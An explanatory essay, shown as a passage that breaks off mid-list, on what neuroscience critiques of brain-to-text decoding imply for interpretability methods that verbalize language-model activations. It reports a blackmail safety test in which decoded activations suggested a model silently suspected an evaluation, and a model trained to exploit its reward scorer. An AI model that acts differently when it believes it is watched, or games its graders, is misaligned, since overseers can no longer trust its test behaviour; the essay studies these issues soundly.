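# What critiques of neural decoding in neuroscience imply for decoding AI activations into text

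## What it means to decode a brain or a language model

Neural decoding is the attempt to predict, from a recording of brain activity, what a person saw, heard, read or did. Neuroscientists have practised it for more than twenty years, and some of their decoders now produce whole sentences. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI language models have recently built a counterpart. They record the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text, then train a second language model to turn them into English. In both fields, the text can be fluent and convincing whether its content came from the system under study, from the input that system received, or from what the decoder learned in training about language and the world. Neuroscientists have argued for much longer about how to tell these sources apart.

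Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety test that checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. In a simulated setting, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 did not resort to blackmail and never mentioned in its written reasoning a suspicion that the scenario was a test. When the researchers decoded the model's internal numbers, the resulting text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Their examples from the same test also include a blunter phrase, "this is a safety evaluation context".

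The natural reading of a sentence like that is that the model had recognised the test without saying so, which researchers call unverbalized evaluation awareness. If so, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act when it believes the stakes are real. But the sentence is also true, since Anthropic did construct the scenario, and a careful reader of the prompt might have guessed this. The decoder started as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, so it could have drawn on what that model had learned about what safety tests look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the model's true belief, so they look for indirect support, for instance by making test prompts more realistic and checking whether such sentences become rarer.

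Researchers have compared the study of AI models with neuroscience before. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argued that people who study the insides of AI models were running into problems that cognitive neuroscientists had already met, such as mistaking the discovery of a component that affects behaviour for an explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, drew on the same history to propose principles for what researchers can conclude from each kind of finding.

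### What the recordings contain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygenated blood flows there, and a scanner can detect the change because oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties. Warbrick (2022), in *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, therefore describes the signal as a correlate of neural activity and not a measure of it. The scanner gives one reading per voxel, a small block of tissue. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* compares a voxel to a grain of rice and puts about 150,000 of them in a typical brain. Newer scanners can resolve smaller voxels, but a typical one holds a few million neurons. The blood response is also slow, peaking four to six seconds after the activity that caused it, during which a person listening to a story hears ten words or more.

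Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure, millisecond by millisecond, the voltages that large groups of neurons produce when they fire together. The brain and skull weaken this signal, and the pattern on the scalp is not enough to determine where in the brain it came from. An EEG decoder therefore has good information about when activity happens but poor information about where, whereas the opposite is true of an fMRI decoder.

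A language model's internal activity can be recorded much more cleanly than a brain's. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of numbers long. Each of these lists is called an activation. The computation at each position can draw on the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of a paragraph may carry information about the whole paragraph, and perhaps about what the model will write next.

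Researchers can copy an activation exactly, without having to measure it through a skull or from blood flow, and the model computes with those same numbers. But they still have to choose which layer to decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded activations from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Activations from just before the middle layer produced text that mentioned this underlying motive, while those from two-thirds of the way up produced text about the specific bad habits that followed from it, but not about the motive. Copying activations exactly also doesn't make them easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares activations to neural activity because both are hard to understand directly.

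### Two directions of prediction

A decoder uses the signal to predict something else, usually the stimulus. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* also allows for predicting an experimental condition or an internal state. An encoding model instead predicts the signal from a description of the stimulus.

Suppose a scanner records two voxels while a person looks at a picture of a cat or a dog. Voxel 1 responds with 1 unit to the cat and 3 units to the dog. Voxel 2 responds to neither. Both voxels also pick up the same random fluctuation, perhaps from breathing, which varies from trial to trial. An encoding model predicts the readings from the picture, giving 1 and 0 for a cat and 3 and 0 for a dog. A decoder infers the picture from the readings. If the readings are 2.5 and 1.5, a decoder that uses only voxel 1 answers "dog", because 2.5 is closer to 3 than to 1. A better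 decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, which cancels the shared fluctuation and leaves 1, so it correctly answers "cat".

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, use a two-voxel case of this kind to warn against treating a decoder's weights as a map of where the brain keeps information. The better decoder relies heavily on voxel 2, which by itself carries no information about animals. They also point out that in studies of vision or hearing, an encoding model runs in the same direction as the brain, from stimulus to response, so it can serve as a hypothesis about how the brain does it. A decoder runs in the opposite direction. It can show that information is present in a form the decoder can use, but it is not a model of the brain's own processing.

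The simplest decoder for a language model is a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes as the same kind of tool as the neuroscientists' decoding models. A probe tests for one property that its builder chose in advance, such as whether the text is in French.

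A far more ambitious method is the verbalizer, a language model that receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes text about it. Some verbalizers, known as activation oracles, answer researchers' questions. The one in the blackmail example belongs to a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second model that tries to regenerate the original activation from the text alone. Like an encoding model, the reconstructor goes from a description to a signal, but its description comes from the verbalizer rather than the experimenter.

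Unlike a probe, which can add little content of its own, a verbalizer can add a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most serious worry about faithfulness is that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to state how much of an answer comes from the evidence and how much was there before it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

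H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence across all hypotheses. The result, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

A hypothetical sorting office handles 1,000 letters a day, 950 for Newport and 50 for Newquay. Rain has blurred one address, and a clerk can read only "New" followed by something like a q. The same kind of blur appears on 40% of the Newquay letters and 10% of the Newport letters, which makes 20 Newquay letters and 95 Newport letters. So 20 of the 115 letters that look like this, or about 17%, are for Newquay. The formula gives the same result, 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.115 ≈ 0.17.

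The blur raised the probability of Newquay from 5% to 17%, but the best guess is still Newport, so evidence can be informative without changing the answer. A clerk who put every letter in the Newport sack without looking at the address would be right 95% of the time, so it is possible to get a high score while ignoring the evidence.

Decoding has the same structure. An encoding model supplies the likelihood by predicting the signal for each possible stimulus, and expectations about stimuli supply the prior. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) note in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* that going from an encoding model to a decoder is straightforward, while the reverse is much harder. When the output is text, the prior is a language prior, meaning the text the decoder would produce, or rate as likely, before receiving any signal. A verbalizer does not work through the formula, but its training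 on text still gives it a strong language prior.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that if a decoder reconstructing pictures from brain activity can only output natural-looking images, the detail in those images doesn't show that the brain region encodes it. Similarly, when a decoder turns a language model's activations into fluent sentences, some of the detail may come from the decoder rather than the activations.

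### Four claims about decoded text

Someone who says a decoder "read" a sentence from a brain or a model may be making any of four claims, and people often shift from one to another.

1. The output is accurate. It matches the stimulus, the label or whatever else the experimenter checks it against.
2. The signal contributed something that the decoder's prior did not already supply.
3. What the signal contributed concerns the system, and not only the input that the system received.
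4. The system itself represents this content and uses it, so that the content makes a difference to later processing or behaviour.

Each needs its own evidence. Evidence of accuracy depends on the test. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a decoder trained to tell one cat photograph from one dog photograph will probably succeed on fresh recordings of the same two photographs, even if the recordings come from the retina, which does not sort images by category. Only success with new cats and new dogs suggests that the signal separates the two kinds of animal. For verbalizers, some statements can be checked against the prompt. Anthropic gives an example of NLA text that wrongly attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt, an error anyone can catch by reading the prompt. But there is no such record for checking a statement about what the model suspected.

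To show that the signal contributed something, a researcher has to compare the decoder with a version that gets no signal or a meaningless signal. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023), a survey, describes a 2022 study in which Zou and colleagues gave a decoder a passage with one word missing, together with an fMRI image recorded for that word. At best, the decoder's first guess from a whole vocabulary was right about 30% of the time. A language model given the passage but no brain data scored only about three percentage points lower.

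A signal can beat that baseline and still reveal nothing about the system except its input. Activations carry much information about the text the model is processing, and a verbalizer may only recover some of that text and comment on it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. Most of an activation oracle's training is predicting the tokens near an activation, so it can answer a question by paraphrasing the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion the usual objection to this family of methods. In the blackmail case, text inversion would mean that the verbalizer recovered the outline of the prompt (the engineer, the affair, the threat of retirement) and itself supplied the thought that the story looked staged. Evidence against this has to come from cases where the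 input stays the same and the system differs, such as two models given the same prompt, or two listeners who hear the same story and interpret it differently.

The last claim is the strongest, and usually the one people care about. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a pattern of activity represents something only if its function is to convey that information to later stages, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Hu and colleagues state as a separate principle that information a researcher can decode may play no part in what the system does. For Claude Opus 4.6, the claim would be that a suspicion of being in a test existed at that point in the computation and affected what came next, possibly including the decision not to blackmail Kyle. Testing this means changing or removing the suspicion, if it is there, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

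A decoder can succeed at one of the four without succeeding at the one before it. Suppose a recorded story includes the word "cat", but a listener mishears it as "hat". A decoder that outputs "hat" is right about what the listener heard but wrong by the usual standard, which is the story that was played. Decoding studies mostly score against the stimulus because the experimenter knows it for certain. That choice penalises a decoder for being right about the system when what the system represents differs from its input.

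## How text is decoded from brain recordings, and how much of it the decoder supplies

The best-known attempt to turn brain recordings into running text is *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Texas at Austin. It used fMRI to decode stories that people heard, stories they silently told themselves, and films they watched without sound. The university's announcement, *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (UT Austin News, 2023), described a system that turns brain activity "into a continuous stream of text". A language model proposed every word of that text, and the decoder used the brain recordings to help choose among the proposals.

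### Searching for words that fit the scan

Three people each listened to stories in a scanner for about 16 hours, and the researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each person. They ran the stories through GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and used the activations from one of its later layers to represent the meaning of the words. For each voxel, they used linear regression to find the weighted sum of those activations that best predicted the voxel's response, allowing for the delay in blood flow. The decoder used the 10,000 voxels whose responses the model predicted best.

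To decode a new scan, the program uses a beam search, which keeps a small set of partial transcripts. At each step, the language model generates likely next words for each transcript. The encoding model predicts the brain response to each extended transcript, and the program compares these predictions with the actual scan. It keeps only the transcripts that fit best and repeats the process until the scan ends.

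Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, a later paper from the same laboratory, give the quantity that the search tries to maximise:

P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) × P(S)

For a sequence of words S and a recorded response R, Bayes' rule gives P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) P(S). The denominator, P(R), is left out because it is the same for every candidate sequence. Here the prior, P(S), comes from a language model.

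Suppose a transcript so far ends with "i went outside to feed the", and the language model gives "dog" a probability of 0.20 and "goat" a probability of 0.01. The encoding model predicts that one voxel will respond with 1 unit to "dog" and 2 units to "goat", with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The scanner records exactly 2, a perfect match for "goat". The likelihoods are 0.399 for "goat" and 0.242 for "dog", so the scores are:

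- dog: 0.242 × 0.20 ≈ 0.048
- goat: 0.399 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004

The decoder writes "dog", which wins by about 12 to 1 even though the scan favoured "goat". Six voxels like this one, with independent noise, would together favour "goat" by about 20 to 1, just enough to cancel the prior, and a seventh would make the decoder choose "goat". If the voxels share their noise, more are needed, so the decoder also models how errors in different voxels are correlated.

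The prior also affects the output by limiting which words the decoder considers. No computer can score every possible sentence, so the encoding model scores only the words that the language model has shortlisted. If "goat" is not on the shortlist, the decoder cannot choose it, however strongly the brain recording supports it.

In one replication, changing only the prior slightly raised the decoder's average score. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, rebuilt the decoder and tested it on one participant's scans from three stories not used in training. They then replaced GPT-1 with a larger model, GPT-2 medium, but only for proposing words. The average score on BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of decoded words that also occur in the true text, rose from 0.185 to 0.195, though the score fell for one of the three stories. The scans and the encoding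 model were unchanged, so the brain data contributed nothing to the average gain.

### What the Texas decoder recovered

Tang and colleagues chose a sensible baseline. They had the language model generate stories without brain data, and counted the decoder as successful only where it beat those stories. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* reports that the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72 to 82% of time points.

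The decoder's margin over a baseline without brain data depends heavily on the measure. Antonello and colleagues repeated the basic design with three people, using 20 hours of training data each, and the decoded text's similarity to the true story was between 14 and 19 standard deviations above that baseline. Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *BrainLLM*, give raw scores for Tang and colleagues' method on a ten-minute test story. Its BLEU-1 score was 0.233, 0.243 and 0.247 for the three participants, and 0.191 with no brain data. The language model could therefore reach about four fifths of the score without a scan, presumably because any two English stories share many common words. The recordings improved the output by more than chance can explain, but the improvement in BLEU-1 was small.

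The decoded text itself gives a better idea of what came from the brain recordings and what came from the language model. In the test story, a woman jumps out of a car and meets a stranger. When she says she doesn't have her driver's license yet, the text decoded from one participant's scan reads "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Press reports quoted this example, and Fierce Network's *UT Austin* repeated it along with the claim that about half of the output closely matches the intended meaning. At the same point in the story, another participant's text mentions getting a license, and the third's has someone calling a friend to ask for a drive. All three texts involve driving, though each came from a different brain and a separate encoding model, which is hard to attribute to the language model.

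About a minute earlier, the narrator says that the stranger washes dogs for a living and wants to be a vet. The three decoded texts describe a man with a degree in art history, a man who does electrical work, and a teacher at an engineering school. Like the story, all three are about education and jobs, but none mentions an animal. The art history and electrical work are specific and fluent details, but they are wrong. At another point, where the narrator realises that she has no light for her cigarette, one transcript includes "i know this will get buried", a phrase people write on Reddit when they expect nobody to read their comment. According to Ye and colleagues, the decoder's language model was trained on a collection of Reddit stories.

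The decoder is also bad at pronouns. "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom," said Alexander Huth, who led the work, in Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*. But an English sentence needs a subject, so the decoded text still specifies who did what, and a reader can't tell from the sentence that this part is a guess.

Antonello and colleagues also ran a test without the language prior. For the brain response at each moment, they ranked the true passage against more than 140,000 others using only the likelihood P(R | S). For the participant with the best results, and with a larger language model supplying the encoding features, the true passage ranked first at over 30% of roughly 900 time points. With the original GPT-1 features, they estimated 11.1 bits of information per two-second scan, enough to pick one passage out of about 2,200. This is much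 stronger evidence than the decoded text that the scans contain detailed information about the story, and it suggests that a good deal of that information is lost between computing the likelihood and producing the sentence.

In the imagined-speech test, participants silently told one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*. Picking one story out of five takes only a little over two bits of information, far less than a transcript of the story contains. When participants watched silent films, the decoder produced general descriptions of the events. The films contained no speech, so the decoder cannot have relied on the sound of words, and its wording could only have come from the language model. Huth concluded that the decoder was picking up "the idea of the thing".

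The decoder worked only with people who cooperated. Antonello and colleagues note that participants could defeat it by thinking about something else while a story played. This was reassuring for privacy, and it suggests that the decoder detected more than incoming sound, since a decoder that picked up only sound should have worked equally well whether or not the person was paying attention. The long training it required also offered some protection, but that weakened in February 2025, when UT Austin announced a version that needs about one hour of a new person's data.

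### Mind captioning

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) wanted to use brain activity to describe what people see and remember, without letting a generative model write the sentences. Horikawa points out that an image-captioning network can write a well-formed sentence even when its input encodes only which objects are present. If brain activity yields "dog" and "ball", the network may write that the dog is chasing the ball, and nobody can tell whether the chasing came from the brain or the network.

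Six people watched about 2,180 short videos in an fMRI scanner. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model turned each caption into a list of numbers by averaging its activations over the words. Linear decoders then learned to predict those numbers from brain activity. For a new video, they produced a target list, and a search looked for the sentence whose own list correlated best with it:

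1. The search starts from a placeholder for an unknown word, which has no content.
2. It blanks out words in the current candidates, or inserts new blanks between them.
3. A second language model, trained to fill in missing words, suggests several ways to fill each blank from the words on both sides.
4. The program computes the list of numbers for every new candidate, compares it with the target from the brain, and keeps the best five, with a penalty for length.
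5. It repeats this 100 times.

Horikawa's method, like the Texas decoder, uses a language model to propose candidate text and brain data to choose among the candidates. But the Texas decoder builds its transcript from left to right, so a wrong word that survives the search influences every later proposal. Horikawa's search can replace any word at any time. The second half of the method in effect turns a language model's activations into text, except that a linear decoder has estimated those activations from brain recordings.

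The generated descriptions were accurate enough to pick the right video from 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. When participants closed their eyes and recalled a video, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best of them, using decoders trained only on viewing. Descriptions generated from the period when participants read a written cue telling them which video to recall, and prepared to recall it, were less accurate and close to chance for most participants. This suggests the decoder was not just picking up the cue. A language prior alone could not produce these results, since it has no information about which video a person is watching or remembering.

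Horikawa's harder problem was to show that the structure of the sentences came from the brain as well. "A bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" use the same words. He ran several controls on this:

- He shuffled the words of the finished descriptions. The shuffled versions still identified videos fairly well, but less well than the originals, and they fitted the target from the brain less closely.
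- He gave the search the true features of a caption instead of features decoded from a brain. It usually recovered the caption, though it struggled with long captions and with captions in scrambled word order.
- He trained the linear decoders on captions with scrambled word order. The output then had suitable words in an incoherent sequence, although the fill-in model was the same as before.
- He replaced the fill-in model with an untrained one that suggested words at random. The descriptions were much worse.

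Horikawa concludes that the structure comes mainly from the brain-decoded features, with the fill-in model playing a supporting role. The third control is good evidence that the fill-in model doesn't impose grammar on any input it gets. But it also shows that the same brain recordings yield coherent or incoherent text depending on the captions used to train the linear decoders, so some of the structure may have entered in training, before the search began. Horikawa acknowledges this, and describes the output as a translation shaped by prior knowledge and not a pure readout. He also notes that his videos mostly showed ordinary scenes. A decoder that recovers "person", "horse" and "ride" can put them in the right order simply because videos and captions usually have people riding horses. A video of a man biting a dog would be a better test, and Horikawa calls for experiments of that kind.

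### EEG decoders that did as well on noise

EEG decoders were a cheaper way to decode text, and for some years their scores looked impressive. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, re-examined a design by Wang and Ji. Researchers had recorded volunteers' EEG as they read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, and had tracked their eye movements to determine when they were looking at each word. A network converted the EEG for each word into input for a pretrained language model, which wrote out the sentence.

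Jo and colleagues' first objection was to teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. In training, it is standard to supply the true previous words instead of the model's own. Earlier studies had also done this when they tested the model. Suppose a decoder has to produce "the film was not very good" and begins with "he". Under teacher forcing, it still gets "the" as context for the second word, then "the film" for the third. Its wrong words never become context for later ones, and it is given nearly all of the answer. Someone using the device to communicate could not supply the true words, because those are the words the device is meant to decode.

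Their second objection was that nobody had tested these models without brain data. They trained and tested several language models on either EEG or random numbers, in every combination. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, in per cent, for two of the models.

| Language model | Trained on | Tested on | Writing from its own previous words | With teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 |
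| BART | EEG | noise | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| BART | noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| BART | noise | noise | 14.2 | 39.7 |
| T5 | EEG | EEG | 16.6 | 43.5 |
| T5 | EEG | noise | 15.4 | 43.5 |
| T5 | noise | EEG | 16.0 | 43.5 |
| T5 | noise | noise | 15.5 | 43.6 |

Teacher forcing multiplied the scores by 2.5 to 3. Replacing the EEG with noise made almost no difference. Without teacher forcing, T5 scored about one point higher with real EEG than when it was trained and tested on noise. That might be a trace of signal, but the gap shrank to half a point on a second set of reading tasks.

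The sample outputs look worse than the scores suggest. For a sentence from a review of a film that was neither good nor monstrous, the EEG and noise versions of the teacher-forced decoder produced the same garbled string. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version produced a sentence saying that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise version produced one about a man's education at the University of Virginia. Both read like the opening of a Wikipedia biography, and both get some credit on BLEU-1 for words such as "the" and "of".

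The problem has persisted since that paper. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) finds that several representative systems still depend on teacher forcing during testing, and that without it they generate nothing useful enough to assess. The problem has also appeared in fMRI research. Suvakovic and colleagues built a second decoder that fed scans directly into a newer language model, Llama 3.2. They expected the model to rely on the text and ignore the noisy scans, so during training they blanked out half of the words in its prompt. The decoder picked the correct next word from 100 candidates about 43% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. When they set every fMRI value to zero, it still scored about 43%. The few preceding words it was given were enough to reach that score, so the proper baseline was 43% rather than 1%.

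Other decoders do better with real recordings than without them. BrainLLM, Ye and colleagues' system, inserts vectors computed from an fMRI scan into a language model's prompt, much as a verbalizer receives an activation. Its task was to continue a text that a person was hearing or reading, given the true text up to that point. As a control, the researchers randomly paired each continuation with a scan recorded during a different passage. The right scans reliably gave better results than the wrong ones. On the dataset with the most recordings per person, BLEU-1 was 0.190 with the right scans and 0.167 with the wrong ones. The right scan made the true continuation more probable in 79% of cases. When human judges compared the two versions' output, they favoured the right scan in 48% of judgments and the wrong one in 39%, and found no difference in 12%. The scans helped somewhat more where the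 language model found the true continuation less predictable.

*Brain-CLIPLM* reports recovering information about specific sentences from EEG, beyond what a language model's prior supplies, using the same kind of reading data as Jo and colleagues. It decodes only a few keywords from the EEG, and a language model then builds a sentence around them, so by design the model supplies most of each sentence. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded single words instead of sentences in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*. They used recordings from 723 people who had read or heard five million words in total. Some recordings were EEG and others were magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Their method could decode words absent from its training data. It worked better with MEG than with EEG, and it kept improving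 with more data.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain activity had the same problem when they adopted image generators. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. In each, a linear "translator" uses fMRI to predict features of the viewed picture, including features of a text description of it. A generator that can make realistic images from text then turns these features into a picture. Both methods had produced striking results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of scans of people looking at photographs.

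Shirakawa and colleagues tested these methods on another dataset, Deeprecon, which was designed so that its training and test pictures shared no categories. The generated images still looked realistic but no longer resembled what people had seen. The methods also produced realistic images from scans of people looking at plain geometric shapes, but those images bore little relation to the shapes. An older method without a text-guided generator produced less realistic images that stayed faithful to what people had seen on both datasets.

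Part of the explanation is that the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fell into about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, tennis and aeroplanes, and the same clusters appeared in training and test. Many test photographs closely resembled a training photograph, even in layout. When the researchers removed one cluster from training and then tested on it, the translator's accuracy at identifying that cluster was often 0%. It placed the pictures in clusters from its training data instead.

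They trace this to how linear regression works. If y₁ to yₙ are the features of the training pictures, the prediction for a new scan always has the form

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

The scan determines only the weights m. Suppose there are three features, for "giraffe", "aeroplane" and "ski", and every training picture is either a giraffe (1, 0, 0) or an aeroplane (0, 1, 0). Every prediction will then have a zero in the third place, however strongly a skiing picture affects the brain. The output for a skiing picture may be (0.6, 0.3, 0), from which the generator will produce something like a giraffe. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, adding more kinds of training examples fixed the problem, while adding more examples of the same kinds did not. The number of kinds needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

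Their most alarming result was that scrambled scans still gave convincing reconstructions. They shuffled each voxel's readings separately across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between a scan and the picture behind it. Then, as the original StableDiffusionReconstruction study had done, they generated five images for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the true picture. The reconstructions were convincing because the generator can only produce the familiar kinds of scene, the test pictures are all of those kinds, and the best of five images was chosen using the true picture. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected images this way.

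The usual scoring method did not catch the problem. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction passes if it is closer to the true picture than to another picture drawn from the test set. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and a decoder recovers the category perfectly and nothing else. It wins every comparison across categories and half of those within a category, so its expected accuracy is

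(1 − 1/k) + 0.5/k

With two categories this is 75%, and with 40 it is almost 99%, even though the decoder cannot tell one giraffe from another. The same caution applies to Horikawa's 50% accuracy in identifying the right video out of 100, because the wrong candidates were mostly on other subjects. This is consistent with his finding that scrambled word lists also did fairly well.

Even a perfect translation of brain activity into image features would not have made these two methods faithful. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators a picture's true features, with no brain data involved, the results had the right subject but did not look like the original. They suggest treating such images as illustrations of decoded categories. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) later broadened the argument by arguing that genuine and spurious reconstructions are equally likely to look realistic, so realism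 is not evidence for either. By contrast, in its worked example, a genuine reconstruction has about a 90% chance of passing a hard identification task with 100 candidates, and a spurious one about 1%. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, describes how, as the signal fades, the output drifts towards the generator's typical picture for the category but stays just as sharp.

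### What each control rules out

A prior-only baseline is the score a decoder gets from predictable language alone, when it runs with the same prompt and language model but no brain recording. A result above this baseline cannot come from the prior alone. Each decoder needs its own baseline. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the Texas decoder scored 0.191 without brain data and BrainLLM scored 0.142, because their language models had learned from different text. With brain data, their scores were close, so most of the Texas decoder's initial advantage had come from its language model.

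One test replaces the brain recordings with random numbers. If the decoder scores just as well, the content of the recordings did not contribute to its score. A lower score is harder to interpret. The decoder may produce rubbish simply because noise looks unlike its training data, even if it learned nothing about particular sentences from real recordings. Jo and colleagues therefore also trained their models on noise from the start, which shows how well a model can score from the training text alone.

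Shuffling the recordings, so that each stimulus is paired with a genuine recording from another trial, avoids that difficulty because the input still looks like brain activity. A drop in the score then shows that the match between recording and stimulus mattered, but not that language or vision was the reason. For example, Antonello and colleagues found artefacts in some of their encoding models that depended on how long a story had been playing, and had to remove them from the test data. Shuffling would also break the link with elapsed time, so such an artefact would look like real decoding. The shuffled recordings must also go through every later step, including any choice of the best output, or the comparison will miss what Shirakawa and colleagues found.

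*Stimuli unlike the training set.* A decoder can pass the other three controls by sorting a recording into a familiar category and letting the generator fill in the rest. Testing on new categories rules this out, but only if the decoder must identify the new category itself. Shirakawa and colleagues' translator often beat chance in pairwise comparisons on clusters it had never seen, but failed completely to identify them. For text, the equivalent is a stimulus that is improbable under the language model, such as the man biting the dog. A decoder that relies on the language model's predictions will get such a stimulus wrong.

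## How AI activations are turned into text

Unlike a brain scan, an activation is already in a form that a language model can process, so the simplest way to decode it is to insert it into a second copy of the same model and have the copy generate text. Later methods train the copy to decode activations. Training makes the text more useful, but it also creates more ways for the text to include content that didn't come from the activation.

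### Inserting an activation into an untrained copy

Two groups published methods of this kind in early 2024. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proceed as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text and copy the activation at one layer and one token.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x", and that leads a model to explain what the placeholder stands for.
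3. Run a copy of the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholder's activation with the copied one.
4. Let the copy carry on from there and write its answer.

They tried this on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", using activations at its last token from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open model. The second prompt listed three other names, each with a short description, and ended with the placeholder, so the natural continuation was another description. With activations from the first two layers, the copy wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With layer 4 it described a title held by queens, with layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with layer 6 Diana herself, including her dates and humanitarian work. The model seems to work backwards through the name, starting from "Wales".

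It is harder to tell where the dates come from. The layer-6 activation may contain them, or it may contain just enough to identify Diana, with the copy's remaining layers supplying the dates from information stored in their weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the insertion can add information. They also point out that nothing more can come from the original prompt, because the second run's input doesn't include it.

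The same doubt applies to their tests of factual knowledge. They inserted the activation of a company's name into a prompt asking for the chief executive. The copy produced the right name 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a probe. But the probe had to learn every executive's name from a handful of training examples, while the copy already contained that information. The scoring was also generous, since an answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at at least one layer produced it.

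Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a prompt that asks the model to summarise a message, with the activation standing in for the message. They also wrote the opening of the reply themselves ("Sure, I'll summarize your message:"), which commits the model to finding a message there. They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had apparently used up what the activation contained. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may hold all of that or only "Mount Everest". So they gave each word a relevancy score:

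score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

This is a prior-only baseline applied one word at a time. Suppose that after "Mount", the model gives "Everest" a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.30 without it. The score is the difference, 0.60, so much of the probability came from the activation. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", "attraction" might get 0.95 with the activation and 0.94 without it. The score of 0.01 means that the earlier words were enough to predict "attraction". The activation may still contain the information, because a word that both the activation and the earlier words support would also score low.

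### Training on questions with known answers

Training a copy of the target model to read inserted activations requires pairs of activations and correct descriptions, but nobody knows what an activation contains. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) supplied known content by giving the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. The researchers trained a decoder, itself a copy of the target, to answer those questions from the activations.

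A decoder given the activations of the instruction itself could simply read off the instruction's words, so in some of the examples Pan and colleagues supplied only activations from the conversation that followed. These activations can still carry traces of the instruction.

The answers used in training, however, describe the instruction rather than the activation. If an activation doesn't contain the answer, training still rewards the decoder for producing it, which it can only do by guessing correctly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues make this objection in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) and suspect that such data encourages both vague and invented answers.

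Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the planted instructions and added two more kinds of training, for about a million examples in total:

- 64,000 questions about planted instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a film review is positive, a statement is true or a sentence is in the past tense. The answers are labels from existing data sets.
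- 600,000 context predictions, in which the oracle has to write the tokens that came just before or just after the activations it receives. The text itself supplies the answer, so researchers can make as many of these examples as they like.

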